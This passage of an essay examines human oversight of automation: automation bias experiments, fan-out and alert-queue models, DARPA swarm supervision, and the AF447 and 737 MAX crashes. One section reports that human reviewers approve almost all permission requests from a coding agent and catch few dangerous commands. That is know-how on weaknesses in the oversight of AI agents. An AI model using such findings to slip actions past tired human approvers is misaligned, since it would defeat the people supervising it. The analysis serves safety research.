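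Matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that answering a true alarm and ignoring a false one are equally valuable, and that the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 percent of the time, while a person who matches by answering three-quarters at random is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The advantage of answering every alarm is even greater if missing an event is much worse than making an unnecessary check.

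If operators matched their response rate to the 1 percent detector in the same way, they would answer about one alarm in a hundred and probably catch one of the 99 real events it signalled. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that unreliable, so this is an extreme case, not a prediction. People may also slow down before they stop answering. In a laboratory task, Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when fewer warnings were true.

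False alarms reduce compliance, the readiness to act when an alarm sounds. Misses reduce reliance, the readiness to assume that all is well when the alarm is silent. Operators therefore tend to respond slowly to alarms when a lenient threshold produces many false ones. If the threshold is strict, the system misses more events, and operators tend to keep looking away from their other work to check the original data.

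Removing useless alarms might help people find the important ones. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the share of alarms that are important from the effect of the speed at which all the alarms arrive. Their 45 participants sorted messages on a scrolling list while judging whether pairs of rotated shapes matched. The important messages made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the list, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds.

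The share of important messages did not significantly affect detection, but the speed of the messages did. People did worse with one message a second than with one every four or eight seconds. The operators at Milford Haven received an alarm every 2.3 seconds, between the two fastest speeds in the experiment.

This does not contradict Bliss's result, because Stanton's participants had to classify every message and could not ignore the list. The experiment had only five people in each of its nine groups, too few to rule out a modest effect of the share. Stanton and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which a new display suppressed 80 percent of the alarms in a simulated disturbance. Operators using it took more actions and needed longer to regain control, possibly because seemingly redundant alarms help operators follow how a fault is developing. The new display also used different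 colours, so the suppression may not have caused the difference.

### Complacency

Excessive trust develops when a machine behaves predictably and the operator has other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

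For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were noticing substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine kept changing.

When monitoring was their only task, Parasuraman's participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which affects people who have nothing to do but watch. When participants also had to handle the steering and the fuel, they apparently turned their attention to those tasks once the routine seemed predictable.

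Checking the automated task less often may have been partly sensible. A person with three tasks should look less often at the one a machine is already doing, and will then miss some of its failures. To call this complacency, an experimenter needs to know how often the person should have looked. The comparison between the two groups shows that a steady routine reduced detection, but not how much checking would have been right.

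### Errors of omission and commission

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever it passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. They had to respond to 100 events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes.

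Half the students had an aid that reported events and gave instructions. Skitka's team warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not report six of the events, and a student who missed one of these made an error of omission. On six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission.

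The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94 percent of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students estimated about 81 percent for the announcements and 82 percent for the instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A survey that measured only how much operators trusted a machine might therefore not show how much they depended on it.

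Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. Someone investigating only those 12 failures would conclude that the aid made performance worse, which is a reason for caution about judging automation from its accidents.

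These figures suggest that the aid would have stopped helping if it had been wrong on roughly 20 percent of events. The students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event where the aid was right and lost about 0.52 for each event where it was wrong, so at that rate the gains and losses would cancel out. This estimate assumes that people would follow a less accurate aid just as readily, which they probably wouldn't.

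### When an aid does more harm than good

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, two American researchers on human performance, looked across earlier experiments for a threshold in the reliability of automated aids. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites their work, puts it at about 75 percent. That corresponds to a *d′* of 1.35, the sensitivity of a detector that catches 75 percent of real events and gives false alarms in 25 percent of harmless cases. Below this level, people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

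The threshold at which an aid becomes useful depends on how accurate the operator is without it. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time might help a beginner who is right 55 percent of the time and hinder an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. The aid's errors also do less harm on cases the operator finds easy, because an operator who can see that the aid is wrong loses only the time it takes to reject its advice.

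Above the threshold, a person with an aid generally does better than the person alone, but often worse than if the person had simply accepted everything the aid said. In principle the two together should beat either one. If their errors are independent and they combine their evidence perfectly, their joint sensitivity is

*d′<sub>team</sub> = √(d′<sub>person</sub>² + d′<sub>aid</sub>²)*

A person with a *d′* of 2 and an aid with a *d′* of 3 would together reach a *d′* of about 3.6. If real and harmless cases were equally common, the person alone would be right about 84 percent of the time, the aid alone 93 percent, and the two together 96 percent.

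People combine an automated aid's advice with their own judgement far less efficiently than they could. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3 and showed how certain it was. They performed about as well as the least efficient models of combining two sources of information would predict, while pairs of people working together used each other's judgements much more efficiently. The participants gave the aid too little weight, whereas Skitka's students made the opposite error when they followed wrong instructions from a different aid.

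The difference may come from how much extra work people must do if they ignore the aid. Skitka's students were steering at the same time, so accepting an instruction saved them from checking the gauges. A person who has only one judgement to make has already formed an opinion by the time the advice arrives and may be reluctant to give it up. The same person could plausibly trust a machine too much on a busy shift and too little on a quiet one.

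Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight of AI: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system could alone. The signal-detection results suggest that pairing a competent person with a good aid is not enough to achieve the third goal.

### Advice from AI in a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which features were partly or fully hidden, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

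In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people's willingness to change an answer after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of switching was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for people with some background, and 16 percent for people at the top. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

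The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice. Only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the curve is uncertain for people who know the most about AI.

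A later experiment measured responses to wrong advice separately. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against a picture guide.

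The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials in which it was wrong, the estimated error rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove this because it did not assign people to West Point at random. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but background in AI had no significant effect in the adjusted model. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common.

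By the paper's count, cadets showed algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate how often people distrusted the AI, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice. The 702 civilians each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis contains 1,592 trials, which suggests that it didn't leave out those where the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues also note that keeping an answer may show confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

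They also call the Vincennes shootdown a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. But Aegis left the identification to the crew, so it gave them no advice to reject.

### Testing the remedies

The usual response to automation bias is to warn people about it. Skitka tested such warnings on 144 students, who did the aircraft task either alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third group was also taught what errors of omission and commission were and how to avoid them.

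| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Must check, plus explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Training that explained the errors reduced them by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Ordering people to check made no reliable difference. None of the training reduced errors of omission, perhaps because people can follow a rule about checking instructions only when there is an instruction to check.

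Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since even the best-trained students followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. A plant manager could reasonably use such training to reduce errors, but could not rely on it to prevent them.

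Skitka's experiment also tested an on-screen reminder and a second crew member. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and it had no effect. Adding a partner to watch the gauges didn't help either. The partner also had to do multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, so an observer with nothing else to do might perform better. But two people looking at the same aid don't check it independently if each expects the other, or the machine, to detect a problem.

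In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the effect of accountability on professional pilots of highly computerised aircraft. Telling the pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that a stronger sense of responsibility would improve other pilots' performance. The study does suggest that telling operators they are responsible does not necessarily change what they do.

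Some of the pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. Operators who are asked after an accident what the display showed may therefore give honest but wrong answers, as the crew of Vincennes did when the Navy questioned them.

Explaining the AI's advice, a popular remedy, can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people examine the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most likely to help when it directs operators to something they can check, such as a particular gauge, and they have time to look.

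Telling people about an aid's reliability has also had mixed results. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when it described testing as unfinished. The description made little difference to the young civilians. The cadets' response was sensible, but the experiment couldn't show whether it made them more accurate, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the signal-detection experiment, the aid gave an estimate of certainty with each judgement, but participants still used the aid inefficiently.

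Another remedy is to insert test cases, so that operators regularly meet the events they are supposed to catch. In the earlier example, adding 10,000 realistic tests to a million cases would produce 9,900 more alarms that deserve a response. Together with the 99 alarms for real events, that makes 9,999, the same as the number of false alarms. An operator who responded to alarms in proportion to their reliability would then answer half of them instead of one in a hundred.

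The experiments support this idea only indirectly. Parasuraman's participants caught more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias with constantly accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Inserting tests could let operators experience failures without making the machine worse. However, it would nearly double the number of alarms in the example, and the benefit depends on operators being unable to tell a test from a real event. Operators may then mistake a test for a real event, as happened in November 1979, when simulation software produced a false attack warning at NORAD. They may also come to expect tests and dismiss a real event as another test.

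### From students to trained crews

Most of these participants were students or members of the public doing a task they had just learned. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice sessions. Stanton and colleagues defend such experiments by arguing that a simple task can reveal basic psychological processes common to everyone, and that a laboratory lets researchers change one thing at a time. Skitka could attribute the difference in missed events to the aid because both groups faced the same six events and the difference was unlikely to have arisen by chance. Accident investigators can rarely make such a comparison because they cannot rerun the accident without the automation.

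It is reasonable to expect trained crews to make the same kinds of errors as students. The pilots Mosier studied made both kinds. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

It is much harder to know how often operators would make such errors at work. A student who misses an event in an experiment loses nothing, whereas a pilot may die, and an experienced operator such as Petrov may recognise a fault that a student could not. These differences suggest that laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem. But the aid in Skitka's experiment failed 12 times in about an hour, while a good industrial controller may run for months without a failure. If complacency can appear after 20 minutes with a routine that fails often, months of correct operation could make it worse.

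Laboratory participants also usually have a reliable source to check the automated advice against. The gauges in Skitka's experiment were always right, and Kahn's participants had a picture guide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check the computer against, so even a crew with no automation bias might have approved the launch. Experiments of this kind measure whether people use good evidence when they have it, so they cannot show how a crew will perform without it.

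For the same reason, a safety engineer could not use Skitka's figure of 3.92 errors out of six to calculate how much an operator reduces risk at a fuel depot. The engineer would have to test the depot's own operators on its own alarms, during both busy and quiet shifts.

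## How many machines or alerts one person can supervise

An operator who can look after one drone or one fuel tank may lose control of ten. Since the early 2000s, engineers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise from how long a machine can run unattended and how long a person takes to deal with it. In practice, staffing has been cautious. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, US rules for small civil drones forbid one person to fly more than one at a time without a waiver. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reported in 2019 that military drones still needed at least one operator each.

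### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise at an acceptable standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time (*NT*) and interaction time (*IT*). Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

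Their example is a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The operator gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Suppose it drives for 60 seconds on average and the operator takes 20 seconds to work out and enter a new direction. Each cycle lasts 80 seconds and occupies the operator for 20 of them, a quarter of the time. The operator can therefore keep four such robots going. In general,

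*FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

which here gives 60 / 20 + 1 = 4. Three robots drive while the operator attends to the fourth.

Designers can raise fan-out by making robots more independent or easier to instruct, but these aims can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons from detailed logical instructions. It might run much longer on its own but take far more effort to instruct. If its neglect time rose from 60 to 120 seconds and its interaction time from 20 to 60 seconds, fan-out would fall from four to three.

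Neglect time and interaction time depend on the operator and the surroundings as well as the robot. Neglect time is shorter when there are more obstacles, or when the operator distrusts the robot and steps in early. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to choose which one to help and then work out what it was doing. For instance, a robot's front camera shows what is ahead, but the operator must remember or look up what is beside and behind it. Olsen and Goodrich thought this effort to regain context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

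Much of the interaction is thinking, which an experimenter cannot time directly. The experimenter can instead give people more robots than they can use and count, at regular intervals, how many are working. If the average is three and the neglect time is 60 seconds, the formula implies an interaction time of 30 seconds. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood developed this approach into a way of comparing control systems.

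### Waiting for attention

An operator with four of these robots has no spare time at all, and the robots would have to stop in perfect rotation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the time a machine waits for attention (*WT*):

*FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Once the operator notices, they need more time to regain awareness of the machine's situation. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of *IT* because they couldn't measure it separately.

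If each robot in the example waits 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 60 / 40 + 1, or 2.5. That delay is realistic, because if driving and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, four robots will each wait about 21 seconds per cycle even when the operator notices every stop immediately. The wait depends on the number of robots, so a planner has to measure or estimate it for a particular number before using the formula.

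Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions with either seven or thirteen events that required a change of plan. Three people used a text table of the schedule, three used a graphical timeline, and three used a timeline that also highlighted future busy periods and suggested changes. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

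Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63 percent of it in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out in the busier sessions by 36 percent with the veto system, which removed much of the routine work, and by up to 67 percent with the other displays. The operators whose display highlighted future busy periods struggled most, apparently because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed existing problems.

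The experiment had three people per display, so it is weak evidence about which design is best. It may also exaggerate how much operators failed to notice. Cummings and Mitchell recorded a lapse of awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, which would include times when the operator was silently thinking about the problem.

They also cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each robot in the field takes up 25 percent of the operator's time, so three would exceed that level. A cautious planner would assign two instead of the four that the original formula allows.

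### Alerts as a queue

Operators also have to deal with alerts, which can be treated as a queue like customers at a shop with one till. Suppose an alert takes 20 seconds on average. Multiplying the number of alerts per second by 20 gives *ρ*, the share of time the operator is busy. In the simplest model, the average time from an alert's arrival until the operator has settled it is

*T = S / (1 − ρ)*

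where *S* is the average handling time.

| Alerts a minute | Time the operator is busy | Average time to settle an alert | Average number unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 0.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 60 seconds | 2 |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 seconds | 9 |
| 3 or more | No spare time | Keeps rising | Grows without limit |

Going from 2 to 2.7 alerts a minute increases the work by about a third but more than triples the delay. Alerts sometimes arrive close together by chance, and an operator who is busy 90 percent of the time has little time to catch up. Idle minutes earlier in the shift don't help, because the operator can't answer alerts before they arrive.

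In the model, alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and handling times vary randomly, with many short and a few long. One operator handles the alerts in order, and each alert waits until the operator gets to it. The figures depend on these assumptions. If every alert took exactly 20 seconds, for example, the 200-second delay would fall to 110 seconds. The figures are also long-run averages, so a short busy spell might end before delays grew that long.

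A more serious omission is that one fault can set off many alerts at once. Reising and his colleagues estimated that operators in a simulated plant took 49 seconds to handle each alarm. If ten of the fuel tanks described earlier raised their alarms together, each five minutes from overflowing, an operator at that speed could deal with only six in time. The day's average alarm rate might still look harmless. Even if alarms arrived separately, at the usual flood threshold of ten in ten minutes, this operator would settle each one, on average, about four and a half minutes after it sounded.

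Handling time is also fixed in the model, but people under pressure can hurry. An operator who spent 10 seconds on each alert could handle 2.7 a minute while busy 45 percent of the time, and would settle each one about 18 seconds after it arrived. A manager who measured only delays would see a large improvement, even if the operator had stopped checking whether the alerts were real.

### Supervising a swarm

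DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger numbers and planned for teams of up to 250 flying and ground robots. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm through a mock town to find and disable targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can.

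Over twelve shifts, software estimated the workload of two commanders every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or 3.1 percent, were above the threshold for overload. The share was 16.2 percent during the first 35 minutes of a shift for distinguished visitors, when the team was trying to keep as many of its 91 real vehicles moving as possible. It fell to 4.7 percent for the rest of that shift.

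Overload did not simply rise with the number of vehicles. The shift with the highest share of overload, about 9.5 percent, was a rehearsal in a hotel conference room with only 26 simulated vehicles. The longest unbroken spell of overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, occurred while a commander was trying to issue instructions through a failing communications system. A single figure pooled from all the shifts therefore gives little information about how workload depends on swarm size.

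The commanders could handle so many robots because they didn't control them individually. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software selected suitable vehicles and planned their routes. In an Oregon State University article, Julie Adams, who led the workload research, compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. Other people changed the batteries and watched for safety hazards. The robots identified targets by reading coded tags, so commanders seldom had to judge whether an identification was correct.

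Both commanders had also helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the team couldn't measure their visual workload and instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This is a large gap because the job depends mainly on vision.

The commanders found it much harder to choose vehicles one by one. One felt "red lined" when he or she couldn't trust the automatic selection and had to name the vehicles in every instruction. This commander once had to launch only simulated aircraft from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The trials support the claim that a trained person can direct 100 robots by choosing tactics, but they hardly tested whether that person could make a separate judgement about each robot.

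Experiments suggest that an operator's performance and workload depend on changes in a swarm's size as well as on the size itself. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished from each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. People were less accurate when the number had just risen by eight than when they saw the same number twice in a row. After a drop of two, they tended to find the task as hard as before or harder, as if the earlier effort had not worn off. The effects were modest, and in a real swarm software could detect a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues also say that no universal limit on swarm size is practical, because the limit depends so much on the task and the controls.

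*Fluidic Body* (2026) describes a way to steer a group of robots by hand. The user moves a virtual fluid, and the robots follow its flow. Users reported less work and a stronger sense of agency, and 88 people who tried it with real robots at a demonstration responded similarly. In principle, controlling more robots takes no more manual work, but this remains untested because the technical tests always used 16.

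### Reducing the load

Organisations can respond to overload by adding staff, grouping decisions, letting a machine sort the cases, setting limits in advance or slowing the work down. A rough way to compare these options is to apply each to an operator who receives 2.7 alerts a minute and takes an average of 200 seconds to settle each alert.

A second operator taking alerts from the same queue would cut the average to 25 seconds. If the two operators instead split the alerts in half and never helped each other, the average would be 36 seconds. Under both arrangements a person can still examine every case, so adding staff preserves control over individual cases better than most remedies do. But the operators also have to coordinate. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders divided the town between them. The team measured the workload of one, who was never overloaded. The other felt busier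 than usual, partly because it was hard to tell whose instructions had caused events near the boundary.

If the alerts come in threes and each group takes 30 seconds, the operator is busy only 45 percent of the time and settles each group in about 55 seconds, including the wait. Grouping works best when the cases are alike. A single decision can sensibly cover thirty alarms caused by one failed pump, for example. But the operator no longer judges each case separately, so one that differs from the rest gets the same answer unless somebody notices it. Hunt and colleagues note that swarm operators often still need to look at individual robots to diagnose faults.

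A machine can triage alerts by ranking them or by removing some. Ranking gets urgent cases answered sooner but leaves the same amount of work, so at more than three alerts a minute the lowest-ranked may never be answered. The ranking can also be wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that picks out the cameras showing the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard sees waving trees. If a program instead settled half the alerts itself, the operator would settle the others in an average of 36 seconds and have full control over them, but would neither see nor control the half the program settled.

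Software agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code, provide unusually direct data on how people handle many approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97 percent of requests for permission to act. Most requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But when 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check as the new default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so the gap between people and the check may be smaller in ordinary use. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's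 plans, which suggests that people examine one large decision more carefully than many small ones, although they may reject a safe plan because they want something else. The Decoder, reporting earlier Anthropic research, says that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions' experience.

Limits set in advance remove the need for many of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can work without reaching anything it might damage, though each new capability requires further configuration. Limits are also useful when the operator can't communicate with the machine. DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications down, when only the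 instructions the aircraft already had could restrain them.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that armed forces should accept this change as robots become more numerous and autonomous. A commander would state the aim, the acceptable risk and the constraints, then leave the details to the machines, much as many Western armies say they do with human subordinates. This could make a large force manageable, but the commander would control any single case only through the limits that cover it, and the machines would have to apply the commander's intentions to situations nobody foresaw. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can satisfy several of the principles behind this style of command.

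Slowing the work gives the operator more time for each case without changing the operator's role, but it lowers output. Reducing the flow by about a quarter, from 2.7 alerts a minute to 2, would shorten the average time to settle one from 200 seconds to 60. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot can go unattended for longer, which is useful if it is studying rocks along the way but not if it has to reach a target quickly. Slowing down is impossible when an attacker sets the pace, as with the missiles Patriot crews faced. Even where a delay is possible, the operator may need to arrange it early. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, requests to postpone a strike were almost always granted if operators made them 15 minutes ahead, and never when the deadline was imminent.

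## Pilots and test drivers as the last safeguard, 2009 to 2023

A pilot or driver usually supervises only one machine, so their attention isn't divided among several. Manufacturers have often relied on this person as the last safeguard, assuming that a competent operator will notice when the automation fails and take over. Investigators could check that assumption against detailed recordings after an Air France airliner crashed in 2009, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

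### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Nearly four hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. He had implicitly chosen the co-pilot at the controls as relief captain, although that co-pilot had less than half his colleague's experience.

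An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals apparently blocked these probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected because the speed measurements no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling. BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found in its 2012 report that the computers had detected the disagreement but displayed no message about it. The pilots saw only its effects, among a rapidly changing list of other messages. They realised they had lost their speed readings, but never began the procedure for that fault.

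A wing stalls, losing lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying instead pulled it up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it rose. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. About 15 seconds after it became correct again, a continuous stall warning began, and the pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly.

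The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The computers were designed to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and they gave no warning without a valid reading. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he reacted by pulling the nose up and the warning stopped, so anyone relying on it alone would have learned to do the opposite of what might have saved the aircraft.

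The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when it was probably already too late to recover. He had not seen how the problem began, and the warning kept stopping and starting, which made the problem harder to understand. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing everyone aboard.

Other cues were also misleading. The crossbars on the pilots' displays, which show where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise it. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but the co-pilots' training had also associated shaking with flying too fast. The pilot flying may have feared they were going too fast, since he said he had the impression that they had speed, and he reduced the thrust.

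Both co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in simulator exercises where they expected the warning. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft, so they had little chance to develop the skills whose loss Bainbridge had warned about. BEA listed the inappropriate control inputs among the events that led to the crash. But it also found that crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, and thought that other crews could fail to react to the first brief warnings, as this one had. The safety procedures assumed that pilots would steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault, so the instructions for diagnosis couldn't help a crew that was unable to steady it.

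### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

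On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right as the aircraft took off from Jakarta. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few commands. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

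A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff produced in 2020, describes how a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening. He told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported the instrument alerts but not the crew's use of the switches, so the next crew never learned about the remedy.

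On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began reading 59 degrees higher than the right soon after take-off. The pilots discussed the switches that had saved the earlier Lion Air flight and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was harder to control. The stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored power to the stabiliser motor and briefly used it to raise the nose, but MCAS then pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

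Boeing relied on pilots to stop such a failure. According to ThePrint, it assumed they would recognise the problem within one second and react within three more. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to make even a partial response. The crew that survived took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS, and the crew of flight 610 never did. Boeing had earlier evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic, according to Fortune (2020).

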